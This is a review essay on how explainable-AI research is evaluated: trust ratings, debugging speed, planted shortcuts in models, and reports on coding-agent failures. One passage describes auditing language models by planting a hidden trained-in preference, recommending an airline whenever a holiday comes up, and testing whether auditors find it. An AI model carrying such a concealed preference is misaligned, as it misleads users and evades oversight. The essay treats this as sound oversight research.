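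The researchers deliberately excluded false alarms because they considered them a problem for the prediction method. That is reasonable for a study of how to explain real faults, but in practice people would also read explanations of false alarms. A convincing explanation could lead them to change a formula that was already right, introducing an error. Adding a few wrongly highlighted cells would have tested this.

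Other studies mainly report which explanations people prefer. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) combined explanations from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown for a model that predicts which files contain defects. The three methods often disagree about which features matter, and nearly 90 percent of participants preferred the combined version, citing less confusion.

Developers understandably prefer less confusion, but the disagreement between explanations may have been useful to them. In Roy and colleagues' illustrative example, SHAP disagrees with LIME and BreakDown about whether a feature raises or lowers the risk of a defect. The combined explanation keeps the feature because two of the three methods agree. Developers can still open the separate explanations, but those who look only at the combined list may not realise that the methods disagreed. Developers' preference for the combined explanation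 doesn't show whether they would find more defects with it.

### Explaining why a coding agent failed

Programmers now also have to work out why AI agents fail. A failed run can leave an execution trace with hundreds of lines of reasoning, tool calls and error messages. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), a preprint, proposes a system that turns this trace into a report with a diagram of the run, a description of the root cause and recommended fixes. According to the abstract, users identified root causes 2.8 times faster than with raw traces and proposed correct fixes with 73 percent higher accuracy. Such claims are typical of papers that introduce an explanation method, so they are worth checking against the data.

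Joshi ran a GPT-4 agent 87 times on programming problems and collected 32 failures. A language model classified each failure, for example as a misunderstanding of the problem or as reaching the limit on attempts, and Joshi's system used this classification to explain the cause. In the user study, ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each looked at three different failures: one as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as the system's report.

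| | Raw trace | Chatbot explanation | New report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | | | |
| Time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Root-cause accuracy | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| **Non-technical participants** | | | |
| Time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Root-cause accuracy | 18% | 52% | 76% |
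| Quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Joshi was right to measure correctness as well as time, and to compare the report with a chatbot's explanation, which many developers could easily get for themselves. Both groups were faster and more accurate with the report than with either alternative.

The figure of 2.8 is correct for the developers (8.4/3.0 = 2.8), but the 73 percent doesn't match any row of the table or the average across developers and non-technical participants. Compared with raw traces, developers' root-cause accuracy was 112 percent (47 percentage points) higher, and the quality of their proposed fixes was 65 percent higher. For non-technical participants, root-cause accuracy was 322 percent (58 points) higher, and fix quality was 171 percent higher.

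Joshi also gives the classifier's accuracy as 82.1 percent, but 26 correct classifications out of 32 is 81.3 percent. He attributes 43.8 percent of the failures to planning, but his breakdown lists only one planning failure among the 32. These errors are a reason to treat the exact figures with caution, though they don't show that the report was unhelpful.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the report. Since each person saw only one failure per condition, an easy failure could make any condition look good. Joshi randomised the order of the conditions, but doesn't state whether each failure appeared equally often in every condition. He also says the chatbot condition included the full trace, but lists only the diagram, explanation and recommendations for the new report. If participants with the report had no trace to read, that alone could have saved them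 a lot of time.

The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. If each developer's answer had been marked either right or wrong, the average for ten people would have been a multiple of 10 percent. An average of 42 percent means that Joshi gave partial credit, but he doesn't explain how he awarded it.

More importantly, Joshi gives no separate results for wrong explanations. The classifier put six of the 32 failures in the wrong category. It was right on 19 of the 21 classifications it was most confident about, but on only seven of the other 11. If he had chosen failures at random, about two of the ten developers would have read a report based on a wrong classification. Because the report names a root cause, developers could simply repeat it, and they would then score well only if it was right.

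Developers who read the report averaged 89 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points. Among ten scores, none can be more than about 2.8 standard deviations from the average, so none of these developers can have scored below roughly 65 percent. If these figures are right, none of them gave a completely wrong answer.

Some developers may have recognised that a report was wrong and worked out the real cause, but this would have been difficult without the trace. It seems more likely that the study used failures the classifier had got right, or that the scoring was generous. If all the reports were right, the study has the same limitation as the spreadsheet experiment, and the drop from 8.4 to 3.0 minutes shows only how quickly people can understand a correct diagnosis.

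## Finding faults in the model itself

A programmer debugging an ordinary program can eventually find the code that causes the failure. A trained model can fail even when its code is correct, because the fault may lie in what the model learned from its data. For example, the X-ray system that detects one hospital's metal marker learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answers in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

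It is hard to notice when a model relies on shortcuts, because its outputs are mostly right. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl et al., 2021) calls such models "right for the wrong reasons" and points out that the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the problem if the test data resembles the training data.

It is also unclear when the search for faults is over. Suppose a developer removes the metal marker from every X-ray and retrains the system. It may now rely on the lungs, or on the typeface the hospital uses for dates. Researchers can only time the search sensibly if they know which fault participants have to find, so they usually plant one.

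### Planting a fault in a model

Idahl and colleagues describe four ways to test whether explanations help people debug a model. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, used three of them in 2016. Their study of a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies belongs to the first row of the table.

| Set-up | What participants do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Study a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations | Naming the wrong reason behind the predictions; judging whether to trust the model |
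| Compare | Choose between a faulty and a sound model of similar accuracy | Choosing the sound model |
| Identify and improve | Suggest features to remove, or correct the explanations | Better test performance after the changes |
| Contaminated data | Look for training examples that the researchers altered | Number found; better performance after correcting them |

When participants judge a single faulty model, lower trust counts as success, even from people who would distrust any model. Asking people to choose between two models avoids this problem, because someone who trusts or distrusts every model can't do better than chance.

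Researchers often create the fault with a decoy, an artificial pattern in the training data that a model can use as a shortcut. Idahl and colleagues describe decoys with two quantities, among others:

productivity = largest share of the examples with the decoy that have the same label

coverage = number of examples with the decoy / number of all examples

They demonstrated this with film review sentences labelled positive or negative, removing every negative sentence that contained the word "movie". All the remaining sentences with that word were positive, so the decoy's productivity was 100 percent, although its coverage was below 3.3 percent. A model trained on this data correctly classified only 47.5 percent of the test sentences containing "movie", no better than chance, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

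Other researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones. This makes the sentences ungrammatical, so participants may notice the decoy without any explanation. Removing sentences instead leaves the others as natural as before, so it is a fairer test of whether the explanations help.

Idahl and colleagues also object that earlier studies mostly ignored how quickly people find a fault. Many studies show participants only examples that contain the fault, whereas developers have to find such examples themselves. With a coverage of 3.3 percent, a developer who reads explanations in random order needs about 30 on average to reach the first sentence with "movie", and 69 for a 90 percent chance of seeing one. At 20 seconds per explanation, that takes 10 and 23 minutes, respectively. An experiment that starts with such a sentence leaves this search out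 of the debugging time. A tool that groups similar explanations could save developers much of the search time, even if it didn't improve any single explanation.

### Heat maps and four kinds of fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether heat maps reveal four faults planted in image classifiers. Two of the faults are in the training data (the first two rows below), one is in the model's weights, and one is in the inputs the model receives in use.

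| Fault | How they planted it | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put all birds against the sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Emphasis on the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training images | Much the same picture whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Replaced learned weights with random ones, layer by layer | Almost no change with some methods |
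| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other images | Often much the same picture as from a model trained on clothes |

Heat maps revealed the shortcut better than any other fault. The model had clearly learned the shortcut, because it recognised backgrounds with no animal in them 97 percent of the time. The researchers compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. Identical maps would score 1 for similarity, and a random map scored almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser standard based on each method's own map of the bare background.

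A heat map can look sensible even when the model is damaged. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map after the researchers had randomised the upper layers of the network. A developer who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could wrongly conclude that the model was working.

Maps for the pictures of clothes can mislead people who judge them by eye. With one simple method, maps from the right model and from a model trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70. They looked alike because both followed the shape of the garment, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.001.

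### Whether people would sell the model

The same paper reports a study in which 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each screen showed them four dogs, the breed the model had predicted for each, and heat maps from one of three methods. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with the means in brackets.

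| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Relied on the background | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, one with a randomised top layer, and one that received breeds it had never seen, and said the predictions were their main reason. The median ratings for the model with random labels were 1, 2 and 1. The 2, for SmoothGrad, is probably an error, because the reported mean of 1.31 is too low for a median of 2.

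Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify faulty models from the heat maps. However, participants didn't need heat maps to reject three of the four faulty models, because they could see that the breed names were wrong. Idahl and colleagues similarly point out that developers can detect damaged weights by monitoring ordinary performance figures.

The model that relied on the background is a better test. It had learned, for example, to associate Chihuahuas with a blue sky. Participants saw it classify dogs on those backgrounds, where its predictions should have been mostly right. They rated it 1.5 points lower than the sound model with Gradient maps and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. Some of the maps therefore seem to have helped, although some participants still recommended the faulty model.

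Every participant saw heat maps of some kind, so the study can't show how much the maps helped. Some of the low ratings might have come from the odd backgrounds alone. Most participants who saw the faulty model said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but they didn't always reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely less on predictions in tasks they know little about. Participants who can't tell a Newfoundland from a Saint Bernard would also miss the model's confusion of the two breeds.

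### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers checking a model for shortcuts usually don't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in this situation, using models that verifiably relied on planted shortcuts. They found that heat maps and other feature-based explanations, concept-based explanations, and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut in advance, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

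A heat map can show that a model uses the background, but not whether it responds to the blur, colour or trees. Concept-based methods typically check whether a model uses a concept the user has named, so they can't help much if nobody thinks of blur. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, the researchers had found early signs that concepts and influential examples might work well for debugging. For instance, ranking the training images by influence let them find a given mislabelled image after checking an average of 11 percent of the set, compared with about half when checking in random order.

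The 2022 paper also found that feature-based explanations can suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use. Such false alarms are a bigger problem when few models have the fault. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and the heat maps look suspicious for 8 of those 10 and for 27 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 35 suspicious models, or 23 percent, have the fault, and developers will waste time on the other 27. An experiment that includes only faulty models can't measure this wasted time.

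Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation method detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. But even if a score shows that explanations differ between faulty and sound models, a developer still has to notice the difference and work out what it means.

### Guessing what a model gets wrong

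If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should be able to predict its mistakes. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested this with 150 crowd workers. Workers saw a photograph and its correct label, learned that a classifier had mislabelled it, and guessed the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five heat maps and similar images produced by three explanation methods.

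Workers were right 81 percent of the time without the heat maps and 73 percent with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment with the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was again lower with the heat maps (63 percent) than without them (73 percent). These results depended on the type of mistake.

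| Likely reason for the mistake | Photographs | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model looked at only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused two similar-looking things | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

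Confusions between similar-looking things account for about 95 percent of the overall drop. Workers can often guess these mistakes without understanding the model, by choosing the option that looks most like the photograph. This is easy when the other options are random, as they were here. The heat maps may have distracted workers from this strategy. Seeing five maps at once may also have confused them, so a single well-chosen map might do less harm.

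The drop for mistakes based on the surroundings is more worrying for debugging, because these mistakes resemble learned shortcuts. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain", although it contained no curtain. People's accuracy in guessing the classifier's answer fell by 18 percentage points on such pictures, even though a heat map that highlights the bathroom should help them guess "shower curtain". The estimate is imprecise because there were only 18 such pictures.

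### When an explanation excuses an error

Explanations can also make people more lenient towards errors they recognise. Kenny, Quinn and Keane tested a handwritten-digit classifier that explained each output with similar training images. For example, when it misread a 6 as a 0, it showed zeros from its training data that looked like sixes. People rated its errors as more correct when they saw these explanations.

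*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) repeated the test in two experiments with 349 people. The comparison group saw unrelated digits instead of the explanation, so extra pictures alone can't account for the effect.

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of errors, first experiment | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Correctness of errors, second experiment | 1.24 | 1.40 |
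| Correctness of right outputs, first experiment | 4.67 | 4.73 |

The difference for errors is about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The ratings still stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the explanations didn't hide the errors. Ford and colleagues suggest that people were more forgiving because they could see that the classifier was working consistently from misleading examples. A developer might reach the same conclusion and correct the training data. But if a study treats low correctness ratings as a sign that people noticed the faults, this useful explanation will seem to have made them worse at debugging.

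The error rate had a clear effect on the trust questionnaire, but the explanations did not. In the first experiment, trust was clearly lower at an error rate of 30 percent than at 3 percent, but it hardly fell further at 60 percent. Trust ratings in this study therefore followed large differences in reliability, as one would expect in a task where anyone can see whether an answer is right.

People also rated individual errors as more correct when they saw more of them, with ratings rising from 1.23 at the lowest error rate to 1.99 at the highest. This could mean people lower their standards as errors accumulate. However, each person saw only about 30 digits, so a 3 percent error rate means a single error, and its rating may depend more on that digit than on people's standards.

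### Debugging as practice for using a model

Debugging might also teach people when to rely on a model. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, they saw the AI's answer and the ten words that LIME rated most important to it. Participants judged ten reviews before a training phase and ten afterwards, and the AI was right on eight in each set.

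In the training phase, 177 participants debugged the AI's answers to eight reviews. They decided whether each answer was right and corrected the highlighted words, then received feedback. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. The results for those who debugged were:

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67% | 63% |
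| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 34% | 28% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

Participants relied on the AI less after debugging, but they didn't become better at rejecting its wrong advice. Before the exercise, they already thought it was right on only about six of ten reviews, although accepting every answer would have given them 80 percent accuracy. Debugging didn't correct this underestimate.

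The choice of examples may partly explain this. The AI was right on only four of the eight reviews in the debugging exercise, which made it look worse than it was. He et al. also suspect that people relied on it too little because they saw its weaknesses early. A debugging exercise can therefore mislead people about how common faults are, even if it teaches them to find faults.

The debugging exercise may not have caused the drop in accuracy. The before-and-after changes in reliance did not differ significantly across the groups, including the one that hadn't debugged. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so participants may have been tired by the second set of reviews.

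Participants learned to correct highlights, and the researchers decided which highlights were right by applying guidelines for spotting fake reviews. They didn't check whether the corrected words had influenced the AI. The exercise therefore taught participants more about judging reviews than about how this AI judged them.

Trust scores on the TiA fell slightly, but not significantly. He and colleagues infer that debugging can calibrate people's reliance and their estimates of the AI without directly changing their trust. Their results don't support this, because neither the estimates nor the reliance became more appropriate.

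### Professional developers

Crowd workers and students may use explanations differently from the people who build models, but professional experience doesn't guarantee good use. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports a 2020 finding by Kaur and colleagues that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. Even experts misunderstood how to read SHAP's charts.

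Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that the practitioners also used explanations to build trust between data scientists and others in their organisations. A chart can help build that trust without helping anyone find a fault.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) write that interpretability tools still have limited effectiveness in practice, despite much work on their design. They argue that individual psychology explains only part of the difficulty, so they studied how people's use of the tools changes as they gain experience.

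Developers may also reject good models because of explanations. Bauer and colleagues (2025) registered a trial to test this in *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*. They planned to have about 200 developers build models that predict apartment prices in seven German cities. Half of the developers would have SHAP charts. Within each group, half would see the real names of the features, such as construction year, and half would see meaningless labels. Developers who don't know what a feature stands for can't object that it has the wrong effect, so comparing the groups could show whether charts lead people to impose their expectations on a model.

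The trial would compare the performance developers expected from their models with the models' actual performance on new data. This could show whether explanations made developers more confident in worse models. Bauer and colleagues planned to run the trial in April 2025. In June 2026, the registry still listed it as in development and linked to no paper, and no results seem to have appeared elsewhere.

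### Testing a diagnosis in a language model

Finding the cause of a fault in a language model is even harder, because the model handles many tasks and researchers can rarely link a behaviour to a single part of it. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name a feature after the inputs that activate it, and can then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

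This sometimes works. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a case in which strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on code that needed them. But they also describe several ways in which a diagnosis can fail:

- changing a feature may affect other behaviours as well
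- the same change may have different effects on similar inputs
- several features may seem to cause the same behaviour, with no clear way to choose between them

A feature's meaning can also depend on the data researchers used to find it. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, a feature that seemed to represent refusing a request in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer who found it in chats might think she had found the cause of refusals when she had only found something that accompanies them in chats.

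Their example of gender bias in translation shows how such a mistake can arise. Suppose every man in a set of training sentences is a doctor and every doctor is a man, and a part of the model becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. That part might represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model infers gender from a person's job, or it might represent "male", which would not. The developer can't tell which from the training sentences, just as no one could detect the misleading explanation of the bail classifier from data in which two features always matched. To find out, the developer needs sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

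Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an interpretation as a claim that a test could prove wrong. The claim should also hold beyond the data that suggested it and predict how the model will behave on new inputs. They argue that researchers could then use interpretation to evaluate models and find faults that accuracy scores miss. Many current interpretations do not meet these requirements.

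The standard also lets a study stop timing the developer when a test confirms her diagnosis, which is a better end point than her own confidence. If she thinks a classifier relies on the background, she can predict that putting birds in the forest and dogs against the sky will reverse its answers, and then try it. If the answers do reverse, she has good evidence for this fault, but she won't know whether the model has others.

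Researchers can use planted faults to test whether interpretability tools help people audit language models. Suppose they train one model to recommend a particular airline whenever someone mentions a holiday, and leave an identical model unaltered. Forty auditors examine both models, half with the tools and half only by asking questions. If 18 of the 20 with tools find the airline preference, compared with 10 of the 20 without, the tools look useful. But if 12 of the 20 with tools also report a hidden preference in the unaltered model, compared with 2 of the 20 without, the tools have mainly made auditors more willing to report a fault.

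## When higher trust and faster debugging count in a method's favour

A rise in trust or speed counts in favour of an explanation method only under certain assumptions. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, observe that studies of trust often don't state their hypotheses fully. Written out, the argument from the two results to the value of the method has five premises:

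1. The ratings measure trust.
2. The added trust is warranted.
3. More trust leads people to use the system better.
4. The time saved costs no correctness.
5. The content of the explanations caused the gains.

Therefore the method is valuable.

### Whether the ratings measure trust, and whether the system deserves it

A trust score can rise because people like a program's interface or have got used to it. Benk and colleagues add that nobody knows what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, or whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Experiments can still compare groups without settling what the absolute values mean, just as a thermometer without marked degrees can show which of two rooms is warmer, provided it responds to heat. Benk and colleagues go too far when they reject such comparisons on the grounds that researchers can't interpret a difference between values they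 don't understand. But researchers do need evidence that their ratings respond to the quality of the system, for instance that they fall when the system gets worse.

The second premise is harder to defend. Visser and colleagues discuss the "explainability-trust hypothesis", the common assumption that explaining a system increases trust in it. They point out that an explanation can also reveal that an output is wrong. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME gives an example of this, yet describes the general benefit of explanations as getting people to trust and use machine learning.

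More trust is still an improvement if the system is better than its users and they rely on it too little. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Participants saw either no explanation, weighted features, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges of values that would have changed the prediction. Later, they chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI's estimate more often than those who had seen no explanation. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so the extra reliance on this AI was probably a good thing.

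Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the explanation types, although they claim that intervals are superior to the others. Intervals were the only type that did significantly better than giving no explanation, and this advantage disappeared when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden. Röber and colleagues measured reliance because of criticisms of questionnaires, including Miller's, but this answers only part of his criticism. They report no results for a less accurate AI, so they can't rule out that intervals make people rely more on any AI, however accurate it is.

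### Whether trust and speed lead to better work

People who trust a system may check it less. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reported checking the AI's claims because they did not trust it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that people trusted more also led them to accept more errors.

The best argument for counting higher trust in a method's favour is that people won't use a system without some trust in it. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Suppose an operator's confidence in her own control of a machine is 6 out of 10. She would switch on the automatic controller if her trust in it rose from 5 to 7, but a rise from 2 to 5 or from 7 to 10 would not change what she does. Trust ratings would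 then correlate only weakly with use, even though trust was essential. This supports the claim that people need enough trust, but not that more trust is always better.

In two debugging experiments, people given bad patches finished slightly sooner but made fewer correct repairs. Researchers can avoid rewarding careless speed by including correctness in the measure. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest counting how many cases a user needs to reach a set standard, such as nine correct answers out of ten. Someone who rushes and makes mistakes will need more cases.

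A good method can also take longer to use. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings alone, with an AI that gave only its outputs, or with an AI that also explained them. When the professionals used the AI to check their finished work, explanations improved their median performance on individual events by about 30 percent. But working with explanations took longer, and so did using the AI as a later check. A team that measured only time would have rejected the more accurate option. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers judged performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours people who agree with the AI. AutoSD's explanations also improved accuracy without saving time.

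The fifth premise fails if any explanation would have produced the same gains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment's conclusion that people take explanations as a general sign of competence, so their mere presence can increase trust and over-reliance. Reassurance from any source helps a nervous user who would otherwise reject a good system, but an empty sentence could provide it with less effort and would also reassure users of a bad system. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) accept that explanations aim partly to persuade, but hold that persuasion should come only from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make.

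### The case for asking people

Trust and satisfaction ratings have some value despite these objections. One argument for them is that people rarely adopt tools they distrust, and even a perfectly faithful explanation prevents no errors if nobody uses it. Hoffman and colleagues recall that doctors would not accept the diagnoses of early medical AI systems on faith, so developers built the first systems that gave explanations. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a revised version of their paper, calls ease of adoption perhaps the most powerful and direct test of a system with explanations. In Kraft and colleagues' study, seven of the eight professionals were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none, which task accuracy alone would not have shown.

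Satisfaction also matters in itself. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish between the goodness of an explanation, which independent judges can assess by its clarity and precision, and explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Judges may find an explanation clear and complete even though it doesn't answer a user's question. Users are the best authority on whether they feel informed, and people who work with a tool every day can reasonably want one that doesn't baffle them. Hoffman and colleagues note that a system that makes work more efficient may not make workers content.

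Finally, ratings are quick to collect. A designer with five drafts of an explanation can't run a large experiment on each, but she can ask a few people to fill in a short questionnaire and then drop the draft that confuses everyone. Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction scale in roughly this way. They asked 35 specialists whether each item was needed, then had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was not quite statistically significant with only eight people, and the bad explanations were easy to spot because they were sparse, partly wrong and full of irrelevant details. The result suggests that satisfaction ratings can catch crude faults, but it doesn't show that they can detect an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

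Benk and colleagues object that a trust score doesn't tell designers what to change. Designers can partly solve this by asking for comments as well. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends studying users' understanding by examining 10 to 12 people in depth, then using a simpler measure in later studies if it agrees with those results. Designers could adapt this procedure. If satisfaction ratings agreed with correct diagnoses in one careful study, a team would have some reason to use ratings alone to evaluate small changes to the same tool.

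Miller, one of the main critics of trust questionnaires, still wants researchers to measure perceived trust because it affects adoption. He also would not want a method that increases reliance while users believe they don't trust the system. Ideally, he writes, researchers would combine questionnaires, interviews and measures of reliance.

The defenders don't claim that higher ratings are always better, either. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, good and satisfying explanations help users understand the AI better, which leads to better performance and appropriate trust, including justified mistrust. Hoffman and colleagues also concede that many users may adopt a system because of shallow explanations, and the later version of the paper adds that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is fragmentary or wrong. So even if the case for measuring satisfaction and adoption is strong,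 the other premises still need testing.

### Miller's requirements and protocols

Miller lists the requirements a study must meet to show that an explanation method affects trust in the right way. The third applies only when researchers measure trust through behaviour.

| Requirement | What the study needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | A task with a measurable outcome | Trust is useful because it helps people predict what others will do |
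| Risk | Participants who lose something by trusting or distrusting wrongly, and who know it | Trust requires vulnerability |
| Reliance | A real choice whether to rely on the system | Someone without a choice hasn't accepted the risk |
| Manipulated trustworthiness | Systems or outputs of known and different quality | Higher trust means little if nobody knows how much the system deserves |

He then describes three protocols that other researchers have used. The first comes from Huber and colleagues, who tested heat maps and summaries of an AI's strategy:

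1. The researchers prepare two AI systems and make one worse, for example by adding random errors.
2. Each participant gains experience of both systems, with the explanation method or a baseline. Half start with the better system and half with the worse one.
3. For each of several new tasks, participants choose which system should do it, without seeing its answer or an explanation.
4. The researchers count how often people choose the better system, and can then add a trust questionnaire.

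If the explanations convey real information, people who saw them should choose the better system more often than people in the baseline group.

In the second protocol, each participant sees only one system and chooses whether to delegate each task to it or do it herself. A good explanation method should increase delegation to the better system and reduce delegation to the worse one. Hussein and colleagues combined the two protocols by showing each participant both systems but still having her choose between delegating a task to the AI and doing it herself. They also asked for trust ratings at intervals, which lets researchers estimate how much a change in the system's quality affects reliance by changing reported trust.

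The third protocol, from Schmidt and Biessmann, uses one system and varies the quality of its individual outputs. It scores trust by comparing a person's answers (H) with the AI's answers (A) and the right answers (Y):

trust score = I(H, A) / I(H, Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one set of answers from another. According to Miller, a score above 1 means too much trust, a score below 1 means too much distrust, and a score of 1 means perfect calibration.

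This interpretation has a serious problem. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its answers are half yes and half no, and so are its errors. A person who copies every answer shares 1 bit of information per question with the AI and 0.28 bits with the truth, so she scores 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Someone who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one scores 0.28/1, or 0.28, which would make her too distrustful even though she got every question right. A person who always gives the opposite of the AI's answer also scores 3.6, because her answers share as much information with the AI's as copies would.

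Miller objects that the score measures agreement rather than reliance. He suggests showing people the task without the AI's answer or explanation and letting them choose whether to delegate it. This would make the third protocol more like the others. But, as in the mushroom study, people who can't see the AI's answer can't use an explanation to judge it.

### One design that tests all five premises

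To test the full argument, researchers can meet Miller's requirements, show participants the outputs, and add a placebo and a diagnosis. Suppose a company uses AI to sort customers' emails into urgent and routine. The researchers choose 20 emails and prepare a sound system that sorts 18 correctly and a faulty one that sorts only 12 correctly. The faulty system makes more errors because most urgent emails in its training data came from phones, so it learned to treat the line "Sent from my phone" as a sign of urgency. Participants can find the right answer by reading an email carefully, but that takes time.

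Each participant works with one system and sees one of three displays:

- the output alone
- the output with a placebo, such as "The system compared this email with earlier emails to determine its urgency"
- the output with a real explanation, which highlights the words that mattered most

The highlights are wrong for four of the emails. They might mark "deadline" when only the line about the phone affected the output. The researchers check this by deleting the words and running the system again.

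Participants accept or overrule each output, gaining 10 cents for a right decision and losing 10 cents for a wrong one. They then rate their trust and report either that the system is sound or what is wrong with it, earning a larger bonus if the report is correct. The researchers record how long each report takes and whether it is correct. The analysis includes participants who run out of time.

The table shows invented results for two explanation methods. One informs people about the system, while the other only reassures them.

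| | Output alone | Placebo | Method that informs | Method that reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound system** | | | | |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct reports | 60% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median time to report | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| **Faulty system** | | | | |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
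| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 62% | 25% | 64% |
| Correct reports | 40% | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Median time to report | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

A team that tested only the sound system could not tell the two methods apart, because both would raise trust by 0.8 points and cut the time by a quarter. Averaging the results from both systems would be worse, because the team would then prefer the wrong method. Average trust is 4.2 with the output alone, 4.1 with the method that informs and about 5.1 with the method that reassures.

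Trust differs between the sound system and the faulty one by 2.2 points with the method that informs, but by only 0.3 with the method that reassures and 0.2 with the placebo. Trust that responds to the quality of the system is at least partly warranted. The difference with the method that informs is 2.0 points larger than with the placebo, which shows that the content of the explanations caused the response.

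A study that finds higher trust should also measure how often participants accept wrong outputs, to check whether they used the system better. If it finds faster debugging, it should also measure how often their bug reports are correct, to check whether they became less accurate by working faster. Participants need to report on systems with and without bugs, because otherwise a method could score well just by making them suspicious of every system.

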